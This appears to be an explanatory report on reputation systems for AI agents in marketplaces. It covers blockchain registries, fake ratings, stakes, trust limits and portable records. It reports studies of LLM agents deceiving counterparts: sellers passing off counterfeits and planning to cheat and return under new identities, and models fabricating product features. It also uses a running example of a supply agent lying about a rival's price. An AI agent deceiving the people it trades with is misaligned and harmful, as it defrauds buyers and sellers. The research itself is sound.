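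Requiring evidence of a transaction would probably help most, because it would exclude ratings from people who had never dealt with the agent. The soda seller could show that the agent paid for the order. But a seller who caught the lie in time and refused to sell would have no payment to show, so the record would miss some of the clearest cases of dishonesty. An operator could also pay its own agent a dollar, rate it, and get the dollar back, minus any fees.

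Matching ratings to payments is also technically difficult. Payments through the marketplace on Base go into a shared escrow account without a job number, and the marketplace then pays the agent at a different address from the one in the registry. The study could therefore check only whether a reviewer had ever paid anyone. A developer in Ethereum's forum describes a similar problem for companies that leave their keys with a regulated custodian. The custodian's key signs both the payment and the feedback, so the history builds up under that key, and a company that changes custodians loses that history.

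The sixth recommendation offers a choice between grouping reviewers by shared funding and verifying their identities. If the registry grouped reviewers by funding, attackers would start funding each address separately, while customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote. Verified identity would be much harder to fake, but the registry would depend on banks or identity companies to check it, much like the credential schemes that already name an agent's operator. It would also give up some of the openness that led its designers to use a blockchain.

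Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested these changes. They suggest that future work could use their data to test how well the defences work against attackers who adapt, and how they affect honest newcomers.

### Has the standard changed since?

Before its launch, ERC-8004 dropped both the 0–100 scale and the requirement for the agent's permission. It seems to have changed less since then. A developer's blog post from spring 2026, *erc 8004 agents onchain*, describes the written standard as still a draft but the contracts on Ethereum as final. If that is right, adopting the recommendations would probably require new contracts, and most existing ratings would lack the evidence the new contracts required. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard and cited the study's results as a reason not to rely directly on the standard's ratings. The paper proposes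 limiting how much credit honest agents extend to any part of a network, so that creating more fake identities there would not increase the total.

The Validation Registry has made the least progress. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on any of the three blockchains by mid-May, and the designers were still revising it with specialists in secure chips that spring. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, a page of developer documentation, lists only the identity and reputation contracts. Other developers have proposed additions. *ERC-8294* would let a network of validators check the same work and combine their verdicts, for example by majority. The proposal is meant to address the risk that a single validator might take a bribe or collude with the agent it is checking, which would make its verdict worth no more than an ordinary rating.

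A rival draft, *ERC-8259*, would give each agent a single score from 0 to 1,000. A contract could reject agents below 300, restrict those between 300 and 700, and admit those above 700 unless someone had reported a serious threat. The draft doesn't specify who may change the score, the question that has caused the most trouble for ERC-8004.

In the discussion of that draft, a developer from Agent Health Monitor, a company that has scored about 20,000 agent wallets, argues that every score should come with a confidence level, because a score of 400 from one observation means something different from a 400 based on 200. The developer also argues that an agent with almost no history should be labeled "insufficient" rather than given a low score. Under that rule, most agents in ERC-8004's registries would have no score, and a seller would have to treat them as unknown.

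## When does the fear of losing a reputation keep an agent honest?

Most agents on an open registry have little or no history. Whether a seller can safely trust them depends on how easily an agent with a bad history can pass for a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on early internet sites such as eBay, where changing names took only a few keystrokes.

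### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

In the model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace some of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change names for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

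If players had to keep their names, a simple rule would be enough to keep them honest: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra point and return as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well.

Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that established players will cheat them some of the time. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. If established players cheated every newcomer, a player who cheated and then changed names would gain 1 point but lose an average of 1.71 points in the next round. Established players therefore need to cheat newcomers only about 58% of the time (1 ÷ 1.71) to make cheating and changing names unprofitable. The average payoff falls from 1 point per round to about 0.95, and most of the newcomers who are cheated have done nothing wrong.

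Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour does much better than one in which established players take from newcomers. Established players must do better than newcomers on average, or somebody would gain by cheating and starting again as a newcomer. Taking from newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because part of what newcomers lose goes to somebody else. Kinder rules are fragile. If players trusted all newcomers but stopped cooperating forever once anyone cheated, a single mistake would end all cooperation. Players could instead waive newcomers' dues after any round without cheating, but a large market would almost never have such a round.

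Dues can be milder than being cheated. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. The soda seller could require an invoice from an unknown agent before matching a rival's price. Honest new agents would get worse terms, but the seller has good reason to insist on the invoice if identities are nearly free.

### One name per person

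Newcomers would not have to accept worse treatment at first if each person could get only one name. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, an intermediary issues each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for an arena, such as one auction site or a group of support forums. People can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others will treat them badly if they do, so everyone has a reason to use the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. People then cooperate as fully as they would under real names.

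The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which identifier. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to sending the intermediary a sealed envelope that contains a letter with the new identifier and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that the sender hasn't applied before and signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the sender can then show to others. Software does this with a technique called a blind signature.

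This solution doesn't carry over directly to AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods for proving that someone is a unique person rely on biometrics or social connections, whereas an agent's abilities can be copied at almost no cost. It suggests basing uniqueness on model fingerprints, statements from operators or staked money. Since agents built on the same model share its fingerprint, the closest equivalent is probably one identifier per operator. The issuer would then have to check whether two companies share an owner.

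### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat

A cheat in Friedman and Resnick's model gains one extra point regardless of reputation. In a real market, an agent with a good record gets larger orders and can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* models this by making an agent's business depend on both its average rating and the depth of its record. In the paper's numerical work, each is on a scale from 0 to 1, and business is the square root of their product. An agent with a perfect rating but a record depth of 0.04 gets 20% of the maximum business, while one with 0.8 on both gets 80%.

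In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee and choose how much effort to put into quality. Or it can keep part of the money customers have entrusted to it, in which case it loses any stake and starts again with a poor reputation.

The incentive to stay honest depends heavily on how long it takes to rebuild a reputation, as a simplified example with numbers that are not from the paper shows. Suppose an agent handles $100 of business per period and earns a 5% fee. It could instead keep half of the $100 and then earn nothing until it had rebuilt its reputation under a new name. Its discount factor is 0.99, so a dollar one period from now is worth 99 cents to it today.

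Cheating brings in $50 at once instead of a $5 fee, a gain of $45. If rebuilding takes five periods, the agent loses five later fees, which are worth 5 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁵), or about $24 today, so cheating pays. If rebuilding takes 50 periods, the lost fees are worth about $196 and cheating doesn't pay. The break-even point is between nine and ten periods.

If the agent has deposited a stake of 30% of its business, or $30, cheating gains it only $15. That is less than $24, so honesty is more profitable even if rebuilding takes just five periods.

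If a better reputation doubled the agent's business, it would double both the gain from cheating and the fees lost afterwards. Without a stake, the net profit from cheating would rise from about $21 to $41 if the agent needed five periods to rebuild its reputation, and the net loss would rise from about $150 to $300 if it needed 50. A better reputation therefore strengthens the agent's existing incentive, whether to cheat or to stay honest, unless it also takes longer to rebuild.

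The full model gives a similar result when reputations change very slowly. Without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if the amount the agent can take from a dollar of business is larger than the value today of the fees from a dollar of business in every period from now on. That value is the fee rate divided by one minus the discount factor. In one of the paper's numerical tests, the agent can take 70% of its business, earns a 6% fee and has a discount factor of 0.9. It could take 70 cents of each dollar, and the fees are worth 0.06 ÷ 0.1, or 60 cents.

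Restarting in this test costs the agent 5% of the maximum business. According to the paper's formula, it should work honestly until it has about 45% of the maximum business, and then cheat. Customers who trusted it because of its long record would then be dealing with it just as it began to cheat. When reputations change faster, the temptation to cheat can rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others.

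The model also shows that an agent that cheats can lose less by keeping its name than by starting again under a new one. If an agent has 800 ratings with an average of 85, one more rating of zero lowers the average only to 84.9. The agent keeps nearly all its business, while under a new name it would have none. In the paper's numerical results, cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent has to start from scratch. A permanent identifier therefore deters cheating only if customers give serious misconduct much more weight than an ordinary bad review.

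### What a stake does to honest agents

A stake ties up money that the agent could have used elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, a $30 stake that costs 1% per period to hold would cost a permanently honest agent $30 in today's money, as much as a cheat would forfeit. If holding the stake costs more than 1% per period, raising it can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. *Tempting the Agent* finds that raising the stake would not turn an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change slowly, if the holding cost per dollar staked is below the fee per dollar of business. The paper does not settle what happens when holding the stake uses up the whole fee.

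Larger stakes also give honest agents less reason to do good work. Good work leads to better ratings and more business, but the extra business is less profitable if it requires a larger stake. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggests paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses. Agents with high ratings also put in less effort, since they have less to gain from improving them, while those with longer track records put in more. The paper leaves testing these predictions against data from real agent markets to future work.

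### Do AI agents respond to these incentives?

These models assume that whoever controls an agent calculates its gains and losses correctly. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave in a simulated market where both buyers and sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a good one, which cost the buyer $4.

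In one version of the market, sellers had only their ratings to lose. In another, they could also stake $8 on a claim, and a buyer who received a product worse than claimed could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. With these payoffs, lying about a staked claim earns less on average than the $4 from selling a good product honestly if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies (6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4).

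Over five runs of each version, counterfeit sales averaged 45.8 with ratings alone and 14.0 with stakes, while average total sales rose from 357 to about 462. Honest trade also became more profitable, and sellers' total profit rose by about a third. When the researchers questioned sellers in the ratings-only market before they acted, every seller described a plan to cheat near the end, and about 63% said they planned to return under a new identity. These were only stated plans, and the questions may have prompted them.

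The size of the improvement depends on the setup. In another set of runs, sellers could talk to one another and received messages about financial pressure. With ratings alone, they made only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales per run. Stakes reduced this to one or none when the pressure came from platform fees or debt, but made little difference in a price war (8.0 against 9.8).

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that a penalty on its own may do little to change an agent's behaviour. They had four AI models write product listings in competition with other merchants, and measured how many of the features the models added were false. Cutting a merchant's reputation and sales after complaints barely reduced its fabrication. Fabrication fell sharply only when the software also followed a drop in the merchant's score with a short note prompting it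 to reconsider what might have caused the drop.

When this note stayed in the agent's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note given at the same times had almost no effect. An operator could do something similar by noticing the lost sales and changing the agent's instructions, but somebody has to connect the lost sales with the lie. Even if nobody does, the penalty gives buyers some protection, because a seller with a bad reputation makes fewer sales.

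A bad reputation also doesn't hurt a seller if buyers ignore it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which customers can't judge which service they need. AI customers bought whenever prices were low enough, without considering whether the seller had a reason to cheat them. Reputation had mixed effects on sellers' honesty.

Lei and Yang and their colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so current agents may respond differently to the same penalties. More capable agents might connect losses with lies more reliably, but they might also be better at working out when cheating would benefit them.

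### Who pays to make a fresh start expensive?

Each remedy for cheap identities also imposes a cost on honest people:

| Remedy | What it does to a cheat | What it costs others |
|---|---|---|
| Verified operator | Exposes it to legal action and makes it set up a new company | Identity checks and less privacy for every operator |
| One device per identity | Makes it buy another device | A device for every honest agent |
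| Entry fee | Makes it pay again | The same fee for every honest newcomer |
| Stake | Takes its deposit | Money tied up by honest operators, and possibly worse service for customers |
| Exposure limit | Caps what it can take | Refused payments, especially to newcomers |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes admitting an agent to a market only once it is linked to an owner with a verified legal identity. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create. It would probably deter a large firm most, because the firm can't easily abandon its name, staff and contracts. A fraudster with a newly registered company has less to lose.

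Hardware can raise the price of a new identity without revealing the owner's name. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes devices whose signing keys nobody can extract. Under a rule like the one at the top levels of Drake's registry, a cheat has to buy another device to return. In the $100 example with five periods of rebuilding, a device costing more than about $21 would make cheating unprofitable. If the agent handled $10,000 per period, the device would have to cost more than about $2,100, so a fixed price that deters small thefts may do little to deter large ones.

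Entry fees have the same weakness and can also keep honest people out. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which 10% of players leave each round and a dollar is worth a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones. To deter a rich player who could gain one point by cheating and then pay to return, the fee would have to be worth about 111 points to a poor player. Poor players expect to earn only about 10 points before leaving, so they would never join.

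A stake can grow with the agent's business, and an honest agent gets it back. The stake doesn't have to be money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time, or that customers' payments could stay in escrow until somebody has checked the work. The paper leaves the details to future work. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to stakes in one respect, because a fee doesn't require an authority to decide who has misbehaved. *Distributional AGI Safety* would give that decision to an independent AI overseer, and the forfeited stake would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

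### Limiting what one agent can take

Customers can also protect themselves by entrusting less money to agents they don't know. *AgentValve* applies this idea to payments between agents by recording how much money each agent trusts others with.

Suppose the restaurant chain's supply agent wants to pay an unfamiliar delivery agent $20. It trusts a warehouse's agent up to $50, and the warehouse's agent trusts the delivery agent up to $30. A smart contract approves the payment and reserves $20 of trust on both links. If the supply agent reports that the delivery went well, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct $20 link between the supply agent and the delivery agent. If it reports fraud, the contract permanently removes $20 from both links. The delivery agent keeps the $20 either way, so the system limits future losses but doesn't compensate the victim.

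If honest agents' links to a cheat's group add up to $20, the group can take at most $20 at that moment, no matter how many identities it has or how much they claim to trust one another. A new service provider can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a fake provider pays as much to enter as it could initially steal. The system needs founding agents to grant this first trust, and its guarantees assume they are honest.

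The researchers tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. They added up to 10,000 fake identities to selected groups. The money at risk stayed at the original limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simpler rules based on total ratings or transaction volume. This result follows from the design's mathematical proof, so the test mainly shows that the prototype works as intended. Approving a payment over a single direct link cost about 4 to 21 cents.

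The main drawback is refused payments. On the Ethereum network, the system approved only 13% of sampled payments with strict limits on the number and length of paths, and 50% with looser ones. Another 44% would have failed under any limits because the links couldn't carry enough money. On a simulated network of 8,192 agents with many more links, the system approved 99% or more when it could split a payment between at least two paths of up to ten links each. It would therefore work better in a market where many agents already trust one another than in a new one, where buyers know least about whom to trust.

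*AgentValve* limits what a dishonest service provider can take from its customers. In the soda case the buyer is the dishonest party, and it pays for everything it orders. The seller would need a different kind of limit, such as a cap on discounts based on an unverified quote.

### Somebody has to notice

All these remedies are much weaker against misconduct that nobody notices. Under *AgentValve*, a customer's silence about a fraud counts as neutral once the reporting deadline passes, so the cheat regains trust and can take the same amount again. The paper acknowledges that its limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to the total over time. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, buyers always learned the true quality after a purchase, which made challenges much easier than they would be for the soda seller.

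Real complaints are less reliable, because some satisfied customers complain and some cheated ones don't. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaint rates up to about 7.5%, slightly above the rate they expect for an honest seller. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under the penalties without such an allowance. But the allowance also means a careful liar could do some harm without a penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that this harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.023 to 0.088 when only 30% of misled buyers complain. If misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, the penalty stops working.

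A good reputation may make cheating harder to detect if customers check trusted sellers less. Yang and colleagues assume this, so they penalize the highest-rated sellers up to 4.6 times as heavily for the same excess complaints. They did not measure how much less customers check.

In the earlier example, with a $30 stake and five periods of rebuilding, an agent caught cheating loses $54, while cheating gains it $45. Cheating therefore pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 83%. If customers notice only one fraud in ten, deterring cheating would take a stake of more than $426. At a holding cost of 1% per period, that stake would use up $4.26 of an honest agent's $5 fee.

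## Would a record earned on one platform count on another?

A large stake is an expensive way to keep an agent honest, and a record shared by several marketplaces could partly replace it. In the $100 example with five periods of rebuilding, cheating gained the agent $45 and cost it about $24 in later fees. If the agent did as much business on a second marketplace that used the same record, it would lose about $49 in fees across the two, more than it gained by cheating. This assumes that news of the cheating reaches the second marketplace before the agent can cheat there too.

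A record earned on one marketplace may not count on another because the second can't verify or interpret it, or because the operator of either marketplace doesn't want it to move. People who sell goods and services online had all three problems long before AI agents did.

### Sellers who changed marketplaces

Amazon once let sellers import their ratings from eBay. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) recounts that eBay protested that the ratings were its property, and Amazon ended the service. The obstacle was the company that held the records, since sellers wanted to move them and Amazon was willing to accept them.

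Sellers on darknet markets, anonymous websites used mostly to trade illegal drugs, have sometimes moved to a new site without the old market's help. Each seller publishes a public key, which buyers use to encrypt their delivery addresses. An impostor could copy the key to a new site but could not read the addresses, so a seller who keeps the same key can show that it is the same seller.

Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, used these keys to follow sellers after a sudden closure. Agora and Evolution together had more than 90% of the market until March 2015, when Evolution's administrators stole about $34 million in bitcoin from users and took the site offline. Sellers who moved to Agora had to open new accounts with no ratings. Their prices fell gradually, by up to 9% after seven to nine weeks. Prices recovered after about three months, which is how long a new seller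 typically takes to establish a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue.

These sellers could prove who they were, and most had been highly rated, but they still had to earn a good rating again. One likely reason is that the old ratings went offline with Evolution. A key can show that two accounts belong to the same seller, but buyers also need a copy of the record.

*Reputation transferability across contexts* (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020) is more optimistic. The researchers linked accounts on three darknet markets, covering more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million feedback messages over three years. Sellers with a good history on an earlier market did better on the new one than sellers who were new to the trade. The two findings are compatible if a record keeps some of its value when a seller moves. But mainly successful sellers chose to keep their identity,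 and they may also have been better at attracting customers for other reasons, so the comparison with newcomers probably overstates the record's value.

The usefulness of a record also depends on what a buyer wants it to predict. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) studied eight darknet markets between 2011 and 2023. Feedback scores, including those sellers had imported from other markets, helped explain how long sellers stayed in business but did not predict which sellers would disappear in the short term. Sellers may disappear for many reasons besides fraud, but a buyer about to send money would care most about the next few weeks.

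### How much people trust an imported rating

Experiments can separate the effect of a rating from the qualities of the person who earned it. For *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023) recruited 180 clients of five Dutch platforms that offer services such as cleaning, babysitting and delivery. Each client saw one invented worker's profile and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire that worker for the kind of job they had last hired for. The profiles differed in whether the worker had a good rating from the same platform, another platform, both or neither, and in whether each rating was for the same kind of job.

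| Rating on the worker's profile | Clients who saw it | Average willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 2.97 |
| Imported, different job | 26 | 3.38 |
| Imported, same job | 19 | 4.32 |
| Same platform, same job | 29 | 4.79 |

An imported rating for the same job had about three-quarters of the effect of a local one, and an imported rating for a different job had less than a quarter. After adjusting for differences between the clients, Corten and colleagues found that imported ratings had a significant effect only when they were for the same job and the worker had no local rating. Imported ratings did not significantly change how trustworthy clients thought the worker was.

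The groups were small, and only about 2% of invited clients responded, so the exact fractions are uncertain. Teubner, Adam and Hawlitschek (2020), in *Unlocking Online Reputation*, found a somewhat larger effect in a survey experiment with 403 internet users. Imported ratings in that experiment raised trust 38% as much as local ones did, according to Corten and colleagues' comparison of the two studies. But Teubner and colleagues also found that an excellent imported rating could reduce trust if it came from a poorly matched platform.

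A rating earned on one platform may mislead on another, partly because platforms use the same scale differently. Uber tells passengers that five stars is the normal rating for a ride, while Airbnb labels three stars "ok" and five "amazing". A 4.6-star rating might therefore be below average on one platform and respectable on another.

People may also say that they value imported ratings without acting on them. In *Takeaway Trust* (2020), Hesse and Teubner found that consumers were generally receptive to imported ratings. But among 4,506 sellers on Bonanza, an online marketplace that displays ratings from other platforms, they found that these ratings had no clear effect on sales.

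If imported ratings became common, withholding one might be risky. In the four experiments in *How concealing sharing economy ratings undermines consumers trust*, participants trusted people who hid their Uber rating on an unrelated platform as little as people who showed a low one, or even less. This happened only when participants thought the rating was informative. An agent with a bad record might similarly gain little by hiding it, provided counterparts knew the record existed.

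### Agents with scores on two blockchains

AI agents have less history to study, but some have ratings on more than one blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues found 629 agents, 0.4% of those registered, whose registration files listed at least two blockchains. If ratings reflected how well agents behaved, agents that scored well on one blockchain should tend to score well on another.

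Agents' scores on one blockchain did not reliably predict their scores on another. Among the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both blockchains rank the agents identically. Among the 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, though with only 28 agents, the true correlation between Ethereum and Base scores could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.5.

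A platform could not fix this problem just by converting one scale to the other, because the study compared the agents' ranks, not their raw scores. The raw scores were also spread differently. Nearly all the agents in the first group had between 90 and 100 on BSC, while the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base.

A more likely explanation is that many of the ratings do not measure conduct. Suspected Sybils submitted most of the ratings on BSC and Base, and two sets of arbitrary numbers would not correlate. Reviewers on the two blockchains also rated different things, such as an agent's "personality" on BSC and its financial risk on Base. The result shows that these scores on one blockchain poorly predict those on the other, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an honest, carefully checked record would carry over.

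Xiong and colleagues therefore warn that each blockchain needs reliable ratings of its own before anyone combines them. Otherwise, fake ratings from the blockchain where they are cheapest would spread to the rest. Suppose an agent has ten honest ratings on Ethereum that average 60. Raising the average to 90 there would take 30 fake ratings of 100 and cost $1.65 in fees. If a combined score also counted ratings from Base, its owner could post the same 30 ratings there for about 8 cents.

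Combining records also requires proof that two registrations belong to the same agent. ERC-8004 lets an owner list an agent's registrations on other blockchains, but nobody checks the list, so an owner could claim a well-rated stranger's registration. A simple remedy would be to make the owner sign a statement with each registration's key, naming the other registration. Trustless Agents Plus, a proposal that Xiong and colleagues mention, would link an agent's identities across blockchains and then combine its ratings.

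Ordinary marketplaces could instead sign an agent's record, much as a bank signs a credential about a company. But a dishonest operator could set up a marketplace and sign 10,000 good reviews. The receiving marketplace would need to decide which issuers to trust, or ask for evidence it can check, such as proof of payment.

### From 300 bookings to a supply contract

Even if a record is genuine and the marketplace that issued it is honest, a buyer still has to work out what it implies about a different job.

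*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. After each job, someone checks the result, and the system records the agent, the task, the outcome and the date. It also records how the checker assessed the work, how strong that method was, and any later dispute or penalty. An automated test counts for less than a review by an expert trying to find faults.

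*AgentReputation* gives the example of a client who needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and ten security tasks that only a scanner has checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single overall score would favour the first agent. The proposed system would ignore the debugging and favour the second, because its security record is longer and better checked. The system could still hire the first agent for a less important audit, or require a larger deposit from it.

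The same approach can also work for bargaining. Suppose the restaurant chain wants an agent to negotiate its supply contracts. One applicant has made 300 hotel bookings without a complaint. Another has negotiated 40 supply contracts and drawn two complaints. The chain thinks unknown negotiators draw complaints on about 10% of their contracts, and it weights this estimate as if it had already seen two complaints in 20 contracts.

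For the agent with 40 contracts, the chain would then expect a complaint rate of 4 in 60, or 6.7%. Its estimate for the booking agent depends on how it counts the bookings:

| Method | What the chain counts | Expected complaint rate for the booking agent | Which agent looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 300 bookings as 300 contracts | 2 in 320, or 0.6% | The booking agent |
| Discounted score | Each booking as a tenth of a contract | 2 in 50, or 4% | The booking agent |
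| Task-specific record | Supply contracts only | 2 in 20, or 10% | The agent with 40 contracts |

The raw score is misleading because a hotel booking gives an agent little opportunity to lie about a rival's price. In the discounted score, bookings count for less because they are weaker evidence, but the booking agent still ranks first. That ranking would change only if a booking counted for less than a thirtieth of a contract, and the chain has no obvious way to know whether a tenth or a fiftieth is right.

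A marketplace could estimate the discount from agents that have done both kinds of work. Researchers have done something similar for human freelancers, using more than a million transactions on the site oDesk to predict workers' quality from their ratings in other categories. The discount would probably differ between pairs of tasks, and a change to an agent's model could make an old estimate unreliable.

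With a task-specific record, nobody has to choose a discount, but information is lost. The 300 bookings may show that the agent stays within a budget and gets dates right, which would also matter in a supply contract. A more useful record would list what each check covered. The chain could then see that the agent had kept to its budget 300 times and that nobody had tested whether it told the truth while bargaining. *AgentReputation* could support this, since it requires each method of checking to specify the properties it assesses, but its cards group the results by type of task.

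Separate cards also make it harder for newcomers to get started. An agent needs a record for each kind of work it does, so even an established agent has to start again when it enters a new line of work. Chishti and colleagues suggest letting new agents begin with demonstration tasks, low-risk work or a larger deposit, but leave the best combination for future research.

They have not built or tested the system. It would need a common vocabulary for describing tasks and checks, which does not exist, and a way to measure how strong each check is. Their scale ranks the methods of checking but doesn't measure how much stronger one is than another. For example, 200 automated tests outweigh 30 expert reviews if a review counts for twice as much as a test, but not if it counts for 20 times as much. Two marketplaces that weight the checks differently could therefore agree on every fact in an agent's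 record and still disagree about whether to hire it.

### Which platforms gain from sharing?

Better records would not help if the platforms that hold them refused to release them. A seller with 800 good ratings on one marketplace has a strong reason to stay, because moving would mean spending months as a newcomer. The seller may stay even if another marketplace with the same customers charges $2 less per sale. Corten and colleagues point out that this lock-in can let established platforms charge more and can hold back innovation.

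A new marketplace has the opposite interest, because it can attract good agents by accepting the records they already have, as Amazon tried to do. Teubner and colleagues suggest that platforms could use imported ratings to compete. The marketplaces most willing to accept outside records may therefore be those with few records of their own to offer in return.

Sharing records can also reduce fraud on every platform that takes part. Resnick and colleagues note that a record confined to one site gives people less reason to behave well, because cheating there doesn't affect their business elsewhere. But the benefit may be unequal. Suppose a large marketplace expels 800 dishonest agents in a year, a small one expels 200, and all of them try to move to the other marketplace. If the two share their lists, the small marketplace gets 800 warnings and the large one gets 200. The large marketplace still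 gains, but it might reasonably ask for payment, or decide that it is better off not sharing and leaving its rival with more fraud.

A platform could try to get most of the benefit of sharing records, while giving up little, by sharing only the bad ones. It would warn other platforms about agents it had expelled but keep its good ratings private. This would help protect sellers from fraud and make it harder for dishonest agents to move, but honest agents would still be locked in because they couldn't get credit elsewhere for their past conduct. Visa, Mastercard and Ant are planning a shared framework but have not promised to let operators take a good record to a competing network.

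Sharing good records could also hurt agents that are new to the trade. At present, they compete on a new marketplace with other agents that have no local ratings, but they would be at a disadvantage from the first day if established agents could bring their ratings with them. Corten and colleagues raise this concern about human workers, and Norbutas and colleagues suggest that portable reputations may have helped a few darknet sellers gain market share. Portability would therefore help marketplaces compete with each other, but it might weaken competition among agents.

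### Would data-portability law apply?

If platforms won't release records voluntarily, the law could require them to. Governments have considered this for human workers. In 2020, two German ministers said platform workers must be able to take their reviews with them, and the European Commission had earlier suggested studying how this could work.

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a service, and to pass it to another service. The right applies to data processed automatically on the basis of the person's consent or a contract. European data-protection authorities interpret "provided" to include activity the service has observed, such as purchases, but not conclusions it has drawn from that activity, such as a credit score.

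A person whose shopping agent uses a marketplace account could therefore probably obtain the agent's order history. A rating the marketplace calculated would probably fall outside Article 20, and so would a complaint from a seller, because the seller provided it. Only living people have this right, so the restaurant chain and the software company that runs its agent could not use it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is broader in some ways, but it covers only services the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and customers, such as Amazon's marketplace. Article 6(9) requires these platforms to give users, including companies, free and continuous access to data they provided or generated by using the service. Article 6(10) gives businesses that sell through a platform access to data from their own use of it and from their customers' dealings with them.

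Customers' ratings of a business that uses an agent to sell could plausibly come under Article 6(10) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It is less clear whether the article covers a buying agent's record. The agent's orders are data generated by its user's activity, but a seller's complaint about a false quote is also the seller's own statement. Most new agent marketplaces would be too small for the DMA to apply. Anyone can already copy ratings from the public blockchain registries, so no such law is needed there.

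The EU's 2024 directive on platform work comes closest to supporting a portable record, because its portability right expressly includes ratings and reviews. But it protects people who work through digital labour platforms, not companies whose software does the work. To extend it to agents, lawmakers would have to decide whether the right should belong to the operator, the principal or the owner of the agent's identifier, if that is someone else.

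Even a broader right would have two limits. It could make one platform release a record, but other platforms could still reject it or give it no weight. Such rights also depend on someone asking for the data, so an operator could request the record of its agent's 300 good bookings from one marketplace and never mention another where the agent had lied to sellers.

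## Who would hold the records, and who would settle disputes about them?

An operator that collects its own agent's records can leave out the bad ones, so somebody else has to keep them. Operators will deny some of the complaints that this record-keeper receives. In the soda case, the seller may report that the restaurant chain's supply agent lied about the current supplier's price. The chain may reply that it did pay $1.00 a can, or that its agent never mentioned a price. Someone then has to decide whether the complaint stays on the agent's record.

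### Six possible record-keepers

| Record-keeper | What it sees | Who pays it | Whom it answers to | Can it exclude an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Payments to many merchants, and cardholders' disputes | Banks, which pass much of the cost to merchants | Shareholders, financial regulators and the banks it contracts with | Yes, by withdrawing payment credentials |
| Credit bureau | Verified people, their devices and agents, and risk signals | Businesses that check agents | Shareholders, those businesses and, for files on individuals, consumer-reporting law | Not directly, but businesses can block an agent because of its score |
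| Web infrastructure firm | Requests to the websites it protects, including visits without a purchase | Those websites | Shareholders and those websites | Yes, from those websites |
| Domain registrar | Who registered a domain name and paid for it | The holder of the name | ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names | It can suspend the name, and any identity that depends on it |
| Public blockchain | Whatever people post | Whoever posts, through fees | No single authority | No, but sellers can refuse agents with bad ratings |
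| Government-backed company register | Legal names, addresses and parent companies | The registered companies | Regulators | Not by itself, but regulators can make registration compulsory |

None of the six would normally see the false quote, because the agent sent it by email. A web infrastructure firm might see it if the agent typed it into a form on the seller's website, but wouldn't know what the other supplier charged. Any record-keeper would therefore depend on sellers' reports, so how it handles disputed reports matters at least as much as the data it already has.

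A record holder's source of income may affect how it handles a dispute. If a credit bureau leaves a false complaint on file, each company that pays for its scores may lose an occasional sale, while the agent's operator may lose most of its business. The bureau still has more reason to please the companies, because they pay it. A registrar has the opposite incentive, because the operator is its customer and could move to another registrar.

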